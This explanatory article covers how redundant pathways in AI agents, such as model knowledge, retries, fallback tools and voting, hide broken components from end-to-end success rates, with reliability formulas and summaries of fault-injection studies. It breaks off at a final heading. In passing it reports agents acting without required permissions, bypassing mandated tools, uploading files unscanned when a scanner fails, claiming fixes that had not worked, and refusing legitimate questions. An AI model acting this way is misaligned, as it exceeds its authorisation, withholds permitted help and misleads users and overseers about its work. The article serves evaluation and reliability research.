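# Hidden capability regressions masked by redundant pathways in AI agents

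## What a masked regression is

A masked regression is a loss of ability in one part of a system that does not show in the system's overall results because another part compensates. In software engineering, a "regression" is something that works less well than it did in an earlier version or state. AI agents are vulnerable to masked regressions because they can often reach the same answer in several ways.

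Nobody has settled what counts as an agent. CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), an overview from the French data protection authority, cites an OECD report that found about ten proposed definitions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a serviceable definition of an agent as an AI that makes plans to reach goals, adapts over several steps and acts on its surroundings (for example, by creating files or using the web) with little or no human oversight.

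An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model uses tools such as a web browser, a calculator or a memory that lasts between sessions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". Developers also use the term "harness", and Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

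A *component* is any part of an agent that can change or fail separately, such as the model, a tool, the memory, a safety check, or a router that picks between models. A *pathway* is a route through the components by which the agent can complete a task. The *end-to-end success rate* is the share of tasks whose final result a grader accepts as correct, regardless of the steps the agent took. An agent has *redundancy* when more than one pathway can do the same job. Engineers often reserve that word for duplicate parts, such as two identical pumps. Biologists use *degeneracy* for different parts that do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others, which better describes a search tool and a model's own knowledge.

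### A search tool that goes stale

Imagine a research agent that answers questions for a company's staff. It can draw on a search tool, notes saved from earlier sessions, and what its model learned from training data up to December 2025. In June 2026, a botched update points the search tool at a copy of the web from June 2024. The tool still returns pages in the usual format, with no error message.

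| When the fact dates from | Stale search tool | Source of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2024 | Still right | The search tool, as before |
| June 2024 to December 2025 | Wrong or missing | The model's own knowledge |
| January to June 2026 | Wrong or missing | Saved memory, if someone asked earlier |
| After June 2026 | Wrong or missing | None |

Someone asks who runs a firm that changed its chief executive in 2025. The tool returns old pages with the previous name, but the model learned the new name in training, and its correct answer masks the outdated result. A question about a novel from 1990 involves no masking, because the old pages still contain the answer and the tool can supply it.

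If the developers wrote their test questions in early 2026, the success rate hardly changes. The tool has a *latent fault*, one that is present but undetected. When the staff later begin to ask about last week's events, no pathway finds an answer, and the success rate falls because of a fault that is months old. A difference between test conditions and conditions of use is called *distribution shift*.

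Real search agents do have this backup. BrowseComp is a widely used benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on these questions without tools. The best of them, MiniMax M2.5, got 44.5% right at least once in four attempts. The researchers then collected 335 new questions, each of which depends on a fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With tools, eleven models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of each set (30% and 31%), so harder questions probably don't explain the drop. These results establish that the backup exists and fails on recent facts, but they don't show a regression happening, because the study compared two sets of questions rather than one search tool before and after a fault.

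The backup is also less dependable than the imaginary case suggests. In another part of *LiveBrowseComp*, the researchers left the search tool running but removed every document that supported the right answer. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools at all. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, saw something similar when they replaced search results with irrelevant paragraphs. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 of them right, but when left alone it answered only one. A bad result can also displace good knowledge. In a case from *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), the model had the correct value of an identifier from training, but web search returned a different one and the final calculation used the wrong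 value. So a second pathway that could do the job masks a regression only if the agent uses it.

Stale results are hard to notice, which helps the fault stay latent. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), researchers put faults into the tools of agents running on six models. The agents noticed a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported problems 26.8% of the time when there were none. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) cites one production system in which a person reading the output was the first to catch 70% of the silent failures.

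### Four reasons a success rate can miss a fault

A component can get worse while the success rate stays level for four different reasons, and only one of them involves a backup.

*Masking* occurs when a task uses the faulty component, the component fails, and another pathway completes the task. Commonplace's *Apparent success is an unreliable health signal in framework-owned tool loops*, a note on agent infrastructure, gives an example in which a script that should fetch a page fails because of a bad file path, and the agent browses to the page directly. The user gets an acceptable result, and the file path stays broken until someone reads the logs.

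*Dilution* can hide a regression even when there is no backup pathway. The component gets worse and the tasks that depend on it fail, but there are too few of them to move the average much. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, tested a food-ordering agent with 238 cases and then disabled its parts one at a time. When they disabled the check that turns away out-of-scope requests, 4 of the 11 cases for that check failed, a drop of 36 percentage points on those cases but only 1.7 points across all 238. They call this "masking", although no backup prevented the four failures. They also describe the effect as "a property of a slice's share of a full suite", which is a good definition of dilution. On a second restaurant chain, where they had only 16 cases, the same kinds of fault moved the average by 6 to 38 points.

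Sometimes the metric doesn't measure the faulty behaviour at all. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but 254 of those 921 runs broke at least one procedural rule, most often because the agent acted without a necessary permission. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such runs "corrupt success". A developer who graded only outcomes could miss a steady decline in how an agent handles permissions.

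The remaining reason is random variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so comparing single runs can easily miss a real loss of two points. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which found large swings between runs, also uses "mask" loosely when it warns that equal best scores "can mask fundamentally different reliability profiles".

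Only the case with a backup is a masked regression, and from here on *masking* refers only to that case. A developer can deal with random variation by running the test more often, and with dilution by scoring each group of cases separately. Neither helps much with masking, because the tasks that use the broken part consistently succeed. To detect the regression, the developer has to inspect the path the agent took or remove the backup.

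Researchers have several ways of interfering with a system to see which parts depend on which. *Fault injection* means breaking a component on purpose and watching how the whole system responds. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes the usual setup for agents, in which a program between the agent and its tools alters what a tool call returns. *Ablation* means removing or neutralising a part, usually inside a neural network, to measure what it contributes. Safety engineers use the *proof test*, a scheduled test that makes a part do its job without help, to reveal latent faults.

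### Where the backups come from

Developers build some backups on purpose, and retries are the simplest kind. With most models, *DrSai* (2026), an agent system for analysing data from the BESIII particle-physics experiment, completed more of its sub-tasks as the limit on retries rose from one to nine. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% if any of five attempts counted. Achieving that gain in practice requires a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. If a test suite can do this, a model that has become less capable may reach the same success rate by taking more attempts.

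A harness may also include a fallback model, which receives requests when the main model fails, or a second tool that does roughly the same job as the first. *Bench2Robust* (2026) tests agents on such equivalents by blocking one of several paths that could each solve a task, so that the agent must switch to another. Agents differ a good deal in whether they switch, so the same spare tool can hide a fault in one agent but not in another. Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave their agents a backup search tool with an intact copy of the documents, then made the main search fail throughout. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched at the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action, and its success rate fell from 50% with a working main search to 5%.

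Reviewers, human or model, are a designed backup as well. If the model that writes drafts gets worse, a reviewer may send back more of them and keep the finished work as good as before. This is *compensation*, a change in other parts that restores some or all of the function lost when one part fails. The extra rounds take more time and money, but an end-to-end success rate measures neither.

Other backups arise without anyone designing them. The largest is the model's own knowledge and skill. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores on a customer-service benchmark and found 11 instances in which the agent skipped the calculator its instructions required and did the sum in its own text. A broken calculator would not have affected those sums. Self-repair can also act as a backup. *Imaging-101* (2026) tested the functions that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for scientific imaging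 tasks separately from the finished programs. When the functions failed their own tests, 25.0% of the tasks still succeeded end to end, compared with 46.2% when the functions passed, so the backup only partly concealed the failures.

Agents also improvise when a step fails. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) lists the common moves: retry the operation, pick another tool, switch to another skill (a packaged set of instructions), or put together a new sequence of steps. In its example, an agent must scan a file before uploading it, and the scanner goes down. The agent may find another scanner or upload the file unscanned, and the user sees a completed upload either way. *AX is the New AEO* (2026), a study of agents that visit business websites, found that agents still answered in about 99% of the visits that hit a dead end, using whatever they found elsewhere. That figure does not show whether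 the answers were right. The model's training supplied only 7% to 10% of the text, whether or not agents could use the site. Web search filled the gap, supplying 12% of the text on sites agents could use and 25% on sites they could not. Which unplanned backup an agent uses evidently depends on the task.

Users can also mask a regression by correcting the agent's work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions between programmers and coding agents and identified 16,118 episodes in which the programmer pushed back. Only 9.33% reached a visible resolution, and 91.49% of those resolutions took an explicit correction from the programmer. That share is high partly because the study counts only episodes with visible pushback, which also means it misses programmers who silently fixed the code. *SWE-chat* (2026) shows a user replying to an agent's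 report of a successful fix with a screenshot of the feature still broken. If the user persists until the feature works, a record of finished tasks will show a success.

Backups can also fail together. If the main model, the fallback model and the reviewing model come from the same provider, one outage will stop all three. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when a single cause disables several pathways that had looked independent.

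### What an unchanged success rate is evidence of

Commonplace distinguishes three ways a run can end: the intended path works, the intended path fails and a fallback works, or everything fails. Agent frameworks typically use the same word to record the first two outcomes.

In a guide for developers, Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer did not think of, and a test that accepts only one route can fail good work. The guide also recommends regression tests with a pass rate of nearly 100%, so that a decline signals that something has broken, but a steady pass rate does not show that everything still works.

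Low scores can mislead too. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a security task on which Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be poor at reusing information it had gathered earlier, mostly because it never reached the point where it had anything to reuse. A final result, whether high or low, is evidence about a component only if that component had a chance to affect it.

Unchanged success is evidence that an agent's parts still work only to the extent that some test answers would have been wrong if those parts had failed. For example, if the research agent correctly answers a thousand questions about 2025, but the model could have answered all of them without the search tool, the results give no evidence about whether the tool has gone stale.

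## Theory: why a success rate says little about a part that has a backup

How much an end-to-end success rate reveals about one part depends on how good the part's backup is, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose an agent has two pathways, and either can complete a task. The first succeeds on a share *a* of tasks and the second on a share *b*. If the agent turns to the second whenever the first fails, it fails only when both do. If the failures are also independent, so that one pathway's failure makes the other's neither more nor less likely, then

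success = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for running many agents together, gives this formula for two redundant providers of a service and warns that their failures may not be independent.

Suppose a search tool finds the answer to 95% of questions (*a* = 0.95) and the model's own knowledge supplies it for 90% (*b* = 0.90). Together they succeed at a rate of 0.995. A bad update then cuts *a* almost in half, to 0.50, but the agent's success rate falls by only 4.5 percentage points, to 0.95. Later, users start asking about recent events, and *b* drops to 0.20. The agent now succeeds at a rate of 0.60, compared with 0.96 if the tool were healthy, so the same fault now lowers the success rate by 36 points.

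Each point that the tool loses takes 1 − *b* points off the success rate, which is 0.1 points in the first setting and 0.8 in the second. Reliability engineers call this quantity the *Birnbaum importance* of a part. Rausand's lecture slides, *Component Importance*, give three equivalent definitions. It is the rate at which the system's reliability changes with the part's, the difference between the system's reliability when the part works and when it has failed, and the probability that the part is critical. A part is critical when the system works if and only if the part does. In the first setting, the search tool is critical only for the one question in ten that the model can't answer alone.

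The part's Birnbaum importance does not depend on its own reliability. Equal drops in a tool's reliability therefore lower the success rate by equal amounts, however far the tool has already deteriorated. A better backup makes these amounts smaller. With a backup reliability of *b* = 0.99, the tool's fall from 0.95 to 0.50 would lower the success rate by less than half a percentage point.

Rausand remarks that gathering high-quality data on parts with very low Birnbaum importance may be a waste of time. This is sensible advice for estimating a system's reliability under fixed conditions, but it is bad advice for finding masked regressions, because a part may have low importance only while its backup works.

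Some parts have no backup. If the same model must read the results of both pathways, and does so correctly with probability *c*, then *c* multiplies the whole formula. The Birnbaum importance of that reading step is 0.995, so nearly all of any decline in *c* will appear in the success rate. The success rate can therefore be a good test of the reading step even when it is a poor test of the search tool.

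Counting failures instead of successes helps somewhat. When damage raises the search tool's failure rate from 5% to 50%, the agent's failure rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, which is also a tenfold increase. A related engineering measure, *risk achievement worth*, is how many times more often a system fails when a part is gone. For the search tool it is 20, however good the backup is, because *b* cancels out of the ratio. But a developer can measure these ratios only after seeing enough failures, and a good backup makes failures rare.

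### The cost in test runs

A milder fault might lower the tool's success rate from 0.95 to 0.85. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, can use the standard comparison of two proportions to calculate how many runs each version needs.

| What the developer tests | Before | After | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|
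| The search tool alone | 0.95 | 0.85 | About 140 |
| The whole agent, backup at 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.985 | About 1,550 |
| The whole agent, backup at 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.9985 | About 15,700 |

With the backup at 0.90, the difference to detect is ten times smaller, which by itself would require a hundred times as many runs. But results near 100% vary less, which cuts that number by a factor of about nine. As a rule of thumb, a backup multiplies the required runs by 1/(1 − *b*).

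A severe fault is easier to catch. Detecting a fall in the tool's success rate from 0.95 to 0.50 takes about 15 runs per version when testing the tool alone, and a little over 200 when testing the whole agent. So a developer with a large test set and a backup that works 90% of the time should notice the fault, provided somebody treats a 4.5-point drop in the agent's success rate as a warning. However, Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs of the same agent can differ by that much.

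These counts assume that the runs are independent. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times on each of nine chemical substances and kept 267 results. Runs on the same substance tend to agree, so the team put its effective sample size between 9 and 267.

### Retries

A retry is a backup that uses the same part again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *UpSkill* (2026) gives this formula for "pass@k", the usual measure of success over several attempts. With *p* = 0.9, the chance of success in three attempts is 0.999. If *p* falls to 0.6, that chance is still 0.936, so a 30-point drop in the success rate of a single attempt lowers pass@3 by only about 6 points.

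Retrying helps only with intermittent failures. If the file path is wrong, for example, every attempt fails. The average success rate of a single attempt doesn't show which kind of failure an agent has. An agent that averages 0.6 might have a 60% chance on every task, so that three attempts raise its success rate to 0.936. Or it might always solve 60% of the tasks and never solve the rest, so that its success rate stays at 0.6 however often it tries. Retries therefore hide a loss of consistency much better than they hide the loss of a particular skill.

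Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests. Depending on the model, the agents completed 38% to 67% of the chains on the first attempt and 60% to 84% in at least one of eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, even a model with a 38% success rate would have completed about 98% of the chains at least once in eight attempts. Every model failed the same 19 chains on every attempt.

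One explanation, from *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026), is that a failed attempt usually stays in the text the model works from, where it can mislead the next attempt. Yang's main example is Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of software issues at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, it would be expected to solve 98.6% within three. In Yang's model, each later attempt has only a 0.113 probability of success. Yang calculated that probability from the three-attempt result, so the fact that Yang's model fits the data almost perfectly does not test it.

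A simpler explanation for much of Verdent's shortfall could be that some tasks are harder than others. Two other agents in the paper started each attempt afresh, yet fell even further short of the success rate predicted for independent attempts. One of them, USEagent, solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in five, against a prediction of 86.7%. Yang attributes the gap to differences in task difficulty.

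As a rough correction for attempts that tend to succeed or fail together, *UpSkill* suggests dividing the number of attempts, *k*, by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between attempts. At ρ = 0.5, three attempts count as 1.5 independent attempts.

### Failures that coincide

Different pathways can also fail on the same tasks. The general formula subtracts a further term, the covariance of the two failures, which is the amount by which joint failures exceed what independence predicts:

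success = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) − covariance

The covariance equals ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)), where ρ is now the correlation between the two pathways' failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this correlation for pairs of language models that judged the same false claims, and found it was about 0.25 between the models' text answers. If the search tool and its backup had that correlation before and after the fault, the healthy agent would score 0.979 and the damaged one 0.913, so the fault would lower the score by 6.6 points instead of 4.5. Correlation makes the backup less useful and the fault easier to see because the backup fails on more of the tasks that the tool gets wrong.

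Even without independence, when a part begins to fail on a task, the agent's result changes only if the backup fails on that task too. The relevant figure is therefore the backup's failure rate on the newly broken tasks, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, rather than its failure rate across all tasks, 1 − *b*. For a search tool that returns outdated results, the relevant rate depends on how many of the affected questions the model learned to answer in training.

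Gorbett and colleagues found that taking the backup from another company helps only slightly to avoid coinciding failures. They also read the models' judgements from their internal activity. By one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By a second method, that share rose slightly. The rate of joint errors depends on how often each model errs as well as how much their errors overlap, so a more independent backup can be the worse choice if it makes more mistakes.

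A check that relies on agreement can also fail when errors coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often.

With three or more pathways, knowing how often each one fails and how often each pair fails together isn't enough to determine the overall success rate. Suppose each of three pathways fails on half the tasks, and each pair fails together on a quarter of them. All three might never fail together, which would give a success rate of 100%. Or every joint failure might involve all three, which would give 75%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail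 at once. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%, while the rate predicted from the pairwise figures was 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 3%.

Redundancy can hide many faults even when failures are not independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), coding agents wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and each program was run on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Grouping the programs in threes and taking a majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, whereas independent failures would have left fewer than one. The remaining failures all occurred in about a third of the groups. The other 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups had no failures,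 so the vote hid every fault in their members.

### Which changes expose the fault

The following table compares the agent with the healthy tool (*a* = 0.95) and the agent with the damaged one (*a* = 0.50) under several changes in conditions. Failures are independent except where noted.

| Conditions | Healthy tool | Damaged tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, backup at 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.950 | 0.045 |
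| Backup weakens to 0.20 | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.360 |
| On 30% of tasks, only the tool can succeed | 0.982 | 0.815 | 0.167 |
| Damaged tool fails wherever the backup fails | 0.995 | 0.900 | 0.095 |
| On 30% of tasks, only the backup can succeed | 0.967 | 0.935 | 0.032 |
| An outage stops both on 30% of tasks | 0.697 | 0.665 | 0.032 |

A weaker backup exposes the fault most. Tasks that only the tool can do also expose it. Overlap between the tool's failures and the backup's has a more limited effect. If the backup works on 90% of tasks, the agent can't score below 0.90, however much the failures overlap.

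In the last two rows the fault is harder to see than in the original test. An outage that stops both pathways lowers the score by almost 30 points whether or not the tool is damaged. A developer who sees only this drop may repair the outage, see the score return to 0.95 and leave the tool broken. A test of one part has to remove the backup while still allowing the part to do its own work, so a harder test is not necessarily a better one.

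### One success rate, many explanations

A success rate of 0.95 can come from a damaged tool and a good backup (0.50 and 0.90), or the reverse. It can also come from two mediocre pathways at about 0.78 each, or from one pathway at 0.95 and another that never works. The formula has one known quantity and two unknowns, or three with the covariance. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More runs would measure the 0.95 more precisely without showing which combination produced it.

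An improvement in the backup can even cancel out a decline in the main tool exactly. Suppose the search tool's success rate falls from 0.95 to 0.50 in the same week that the developer installs a model that knows more, which raises the backup's success rate from 0.90 to 0.99. The agent's overall success rate stays at 0.995.

If failures are independent, a score of 0.995 means that at least one pathway works at least 93% of the time, but we can't tell which one from the score.

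*Compositional Underdetermination in AI Agents*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a broader argument of this kind about "compositional" ability, the ability to combine reusable skills in new ways. An agent may succeed on tasks that seem to require this ability by following brittle routines that fit only those tasks. The paper groups agents whose behaviour is equivalent and argues that agents in the same group can plan, call tools, retrieve information or combine safety constraints in incompatible ways. It concludes that claims about compositional ability need diagnostic evidence alongside success rates, and proposes a minimum diagnostic for each kind of claim.

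A success rate doesn't establish which mechanism produced it, because any finite set of results fits many mechanisms. *Disassociating performance from compositional feature learning* (2025), for example, reports systems that handled unfamiliar cases of a task without using compositional strategies. But the difference doesn't matter to a user if the mechanisms would give the same results in every condition of use. Doubt about the mechanism matters when someone can name a rival explanation and a realistic condition in which it predicts a different result. A masked regression meets that standard, because the healthy and damaged agents give different results once the backup weakens.

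It may be possible to get the missing evidence without looking inside the agent, by changing the conditions and watching the results. This can separate explanations that a single score cannot. *Position* (2026), which calls for a behavioural science of AI agents, recommends this approach. It borrows the term *equifinality* from the behavioural sciences for cases where different pathways lead to the same endpoint.

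Luo and Peng (2026) show in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* that such a test can work. They gave agents the same questions under three conditions: with only the permitted information, with an added source that contained the right answer, and with a matching source that contained a wrong one. On 135 questions, the agents scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the right answer than with the wrong one. The researchers could therefore tell, without looking inside the models, that the agents' success evidently depended on what the added source contained.

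Their results also contain something close to masking. With only the permitted information, the larger of two Qwen2.5 models beat the smaller by 5.0 points. When a source with the right answer was available, the difference was −0.6 points, too small to show that either was better. The second route to the answer hid a measurable difference in ability, though this was a difference between two models rather than between one model before and after a decline.

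Diagnostics also have limits. A search tool may pass a separate test and still fail inside the agent because the agent sends it different queries. Intermediate checkpoints don't help if the agent rarely reaches them, as happened in one task in *Beyond End-to-End Success*. For two pathways, the minimum is to measure each one alone and then both together on the same tasks, which gives *a*, *b* and the covariance.

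### Whether the agent notices

The two-pathway formula takes for granted that the agent notices every failure of the first pathway, switches, and keeps the right answer. Suppose instead that it notices a failure and switches with probability *d*. Then

success = *a* + (1 − *a*)*db*

and each point the tool loses costs 1 − *db* points. If *d* is 0, the agent never switches, and the fault shows in full.

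*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* gives detection rates of *d* = 0.913 when a tool reports an error and *d* = 0.588 when it returns a wrong value in the right format. If the agent always switched to the backup after noticing a failure, the tool's fall from 0.95 to 0.50 would lower the agent's success rate by 8 points in the first case and 21 in the second. If the agent also noticed every failure, the drop would be 4.5 points. The basic formula assumes that it does, so it overstates how well real agents mask faults. A crash is also easier to mask than a plausible wrong value, although it is easier to find in the logs.

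False alarms can reduce performance further, because an agent that distrusts a good result may replace it with a worse one from the backup. The formula also assumes that the backup is just as capable after a failed first attempt. This may not hold if the first attempt returns a misleading search result or uses up the time or money allowed for the task.

If an agent combines several answers instead of switching, the rule for combining them can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues write the failure rate of such a system as *v* + (1 − *v*)*m*, where *v* is the chance that the voting step fails and *m* is the chance that too many of the models fail. Adding models can reduce *m* but not *v*. They estimate that a voting step that failed 5% of the time would cancel most of the system's advantage over the second-best of its three models.

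In their experiment, the models read official web pages and listed the hazard statements for each substance. On substances with more than one statement, the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed in 30 of 70 runs, while the majority vote failed in one. In all, the vote masked 36 of 37 failures by individual models. The exception came when a server error removed one model's answer. The rule then required the remaining two to agree, and one of them had left out a statement.

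## Experiments that break one part of an agent

An experimenter can test whether a backup hides a fault by breaking the same part twice, once with the backup available and once without it. If performance drops far more without the backup, the backup was compensating for the fault. Most fault-injection studies of agents break a part only once, so their results depend on whatever backups the agent had.

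### Disabling one layer at a time

The food-ordering agent in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* has layers with separate jobs, such as matching a customer's words to menu items or splitting a request into smaller goals. Zhang and colleagues wrote a set of test cases, called a slice, for each layer. Each case gives the layer an input and compares its output with the expected one. Of the 238 cases, 225 run without a language model, so they give the same result every time and take 2.4 seconds in all. A single live conversation with the agent takes a median of 73 seconds. The developers can therefore run these tests on every code change, and they block any change that lowers a slice's pass rate.

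A slice with no cases gets a blank score, never 100%. Four of the 23 slices were blank at the time of the study, including those for memory and for choosing tools. An ordinary average would leave such layers out. The blank score for choosing tools reflected a real gap in testing, because a fault in that layer had stopped the live agent from placing confirmed orders.

The researchers replaced seven layers, one at a time, with versions that did nothing useful, and ran the tests after each change. They did not change the safety and pricing code. The numbers of failed cases below are calculated from the percentages they report.

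| Disabled layer | Failures in its own slice | Failures in all 238 cases | Drop in its own slice | Drop overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope check | 4 of 11 | 4 | 36 points | 1.7 points |
| Signals of customer intent | 5 of 20 | 10 | 25 points | 4.2 points |
| Escalation of requests | 8 of 16 | 11 | 50 points | 4.6 points |
| Input screening | 12 of 19 | 12 | 63 points | 5.0 points |
| Rewording of requests | 12 of 15 | 14 | 80 points | 5.9 points |
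| Splitting into smaller goals | 10 of 11 | 14 | 91 points | 5.9 points |
| Matching words to menu items | 20 of 21 | 63 | 95 points | 26.5 points |

The first six faults had mostly local effects. The seventh damaged nine slices, because many other layers use the menu lookup.

The small overall drops reflect dilution rather than masking. In most of the failed cases no backup could have helped, because the tests check a layer's output without letting the language model compensate for errors. In a live conversation, the model might well handle a request that the rewording layer had left unchanged. The experiment doesn't measure this, so we can't tell from it how much of the damage a customer would have noticed.

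Some cases, including half of the escalation cases, kept passing even though the layer they tested was disabled. The right decision in those escalation cases was presumably not to escalate. A test can't detect that a layer is disabled if the correct result is for that layer to do nothing.

In five of the seven experiments, scores fell furthest on the disabled layer's own slice of the tests, and in the other two that slice had the second-largest drop. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly by design, since they wrote each slice to test its layer. Most other slices stayed level, which is more informative because it lets a developer see where the fault is. In an early version, orders left over from one round of tests caused failures in the next even with nothing broken, so the researchers had to rebuild the agent for every round.

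The researchers repeated the seven faults on a version of the agent for Starbucks in Singapore, using 16 new cases. Scores on the matching slices fell by 50 to 100 points, and for six of the seven faults no other slice changed. The method works on a second menu, though the researchers chose the faults themselves.

The tests were worse at catching faults that the researchers had not chosen. The researchers restored the old code behind two real faults from the agent's history. One had made the agent refuse legitimate questions about what it could do, and the other had broken references to items it had suggested earlier. Neither fault changed the score of any slice, because no test case covered either behaviour. The blank-score rule didn't help either, because it flags only layers that have no tests.

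### Faults in every tool

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested whole agents, which had a chance to compensate for faults. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers put a program between the agent and its tools. This program could return an error, corrupt a result, delay it or never reply.

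To choose a realistic mix of faults, the researchers collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public projects that provide MCP tools. A language model classified the reported failures, and two researchers checked a sample of 117 threads. In the resulting mix, 71% of the faults are explicit errors, 19% wrong or malformed results, and 10% delays or missing replies. Of all the faults, 91% are permanent. The researchers treat this mix as a stress test, because people are more likely to report a fault that keeps happening.

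The experiment covered 25 tasks with two models (gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B), three agent frameworks and three repetitions. Each combination ran without the extra program, with the program passing everything through unchanged, and with faults, for 1,350 runs in all. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 10.

With faults, the average task-completion score fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. In 55 of the 450 runs that were meant to have faults, no fault occurred, either because the agent never called a tool or an intermittent fault never fired. Excluding those runs, the score fell 67%.

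These agents clearly had no backup that could do most of the tools' work. However, the faults were unusually hard to work around, because once a permanent fault began, it affected every later call to every tool. As in a common-cause failure, the agent lost the alternatives along with the tool it had tried first. The main backup left was the model's own knowledge, and the results for individual tasks fit this explanation. Scores fell by only 19% on unit conversion, which a model can do unaided, but by 82% on a task about national parks and 97% on one about trends in video games.

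The design also makes it hard to judge whether switching tools helps. After a failure, the planning loop from MCP-Bench, one of the three frameworks, usually tried a different tool, while LangChain more often stopped using tools and answered with the information it had. The planning loop lost about 0.9 points more than LangChain, but it also made more calls and so encountered more faults, and the tools it switched to were broken too. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage.

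Agents also seemed to have trouble recognising bad results. Runs in which a permanent fault replaced words in the tools' output averaged 7.5 faulty calls, compared with 4.2 when the tools returned explicit errors. Agents evidently kept using a tool when its calls appeared to succeed. When they saw errors, they typically assumed the problem was temporary and retried with slightly different inputs.

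Most runs with faults still ended with an answer, but the answer was often poor, so a developer who counted only finished runs would have missed most of this damage. The smaller model finished 95.6% of its runs with faults, down from 99.1% without them, and the larger one finished 91.1%, down from 96.9%.

### Answers that bypass the tool

Some agents gave good answers without using the tools properly. Iannillo and colleagues call a run a "tool bypass" if it scores at least 4 for fulfilling the task but less than 2 for appropriate use of tools. In the clearest example, a unit-conversion run on the larger model, the agent worked out every conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilment and 1.2 for tool use.

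That run belonged to the condition with faults, but the agent never called the converter, so the faults could not have affected it. In 17 of the 27 bypass runs in that condition, the agent made no tool calls, so at most ten could involve masking.

Agents sometimes bypassed a tool even when there was no fault, a habit that would hide a broken tool. Bypass occurred in 27 of 450 runs with faults (6.0%), in 21 with the extra program passing everything through (4.7%), and in 16 without the program (3.6%), so faults were not the main cause. Only one framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK, showed an increase with faults, from 3 runs to 9, and chance could explain that.

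The researchers also calculated a "grounded" score, which gives a run no fulfilment credit if it scores below 2 for tool use. When the tools were faulty, this score fell by 63%, compared with 58% for the ordinary fulfilment score. Answers with little or no basis in tool results therefore hid a small part of the damage. Such answers earned 16% of all fulfilment credit when the tools were faulty and 5% when the tools worked.

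The grounded score has a drawback, because an answer from memory can be correct. The ordinary score is better for a user who only wants to know how many kilometres are in 26 miles, since it makes little difference to them where the answer came from. The grounded score is more useful to a developer testing the converter, because an answer from memory doesn't show whether the converter works.

Training can also lead an agent to abandon a tool. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes an agent that could zoom in on parts of an image. During training, it gradually stopped zooming but stayed accurate. A second agent, barred from zooming in both training and testing, scored 58.1%, only 1.1 points below the first. The paper suggests that early practice with the tool had taught the first agent something it could later do without zooming. Once that agent had stopped using the tool, breaking it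 would not have changed the agent's success rate.

### Removing the tool and its backup separately

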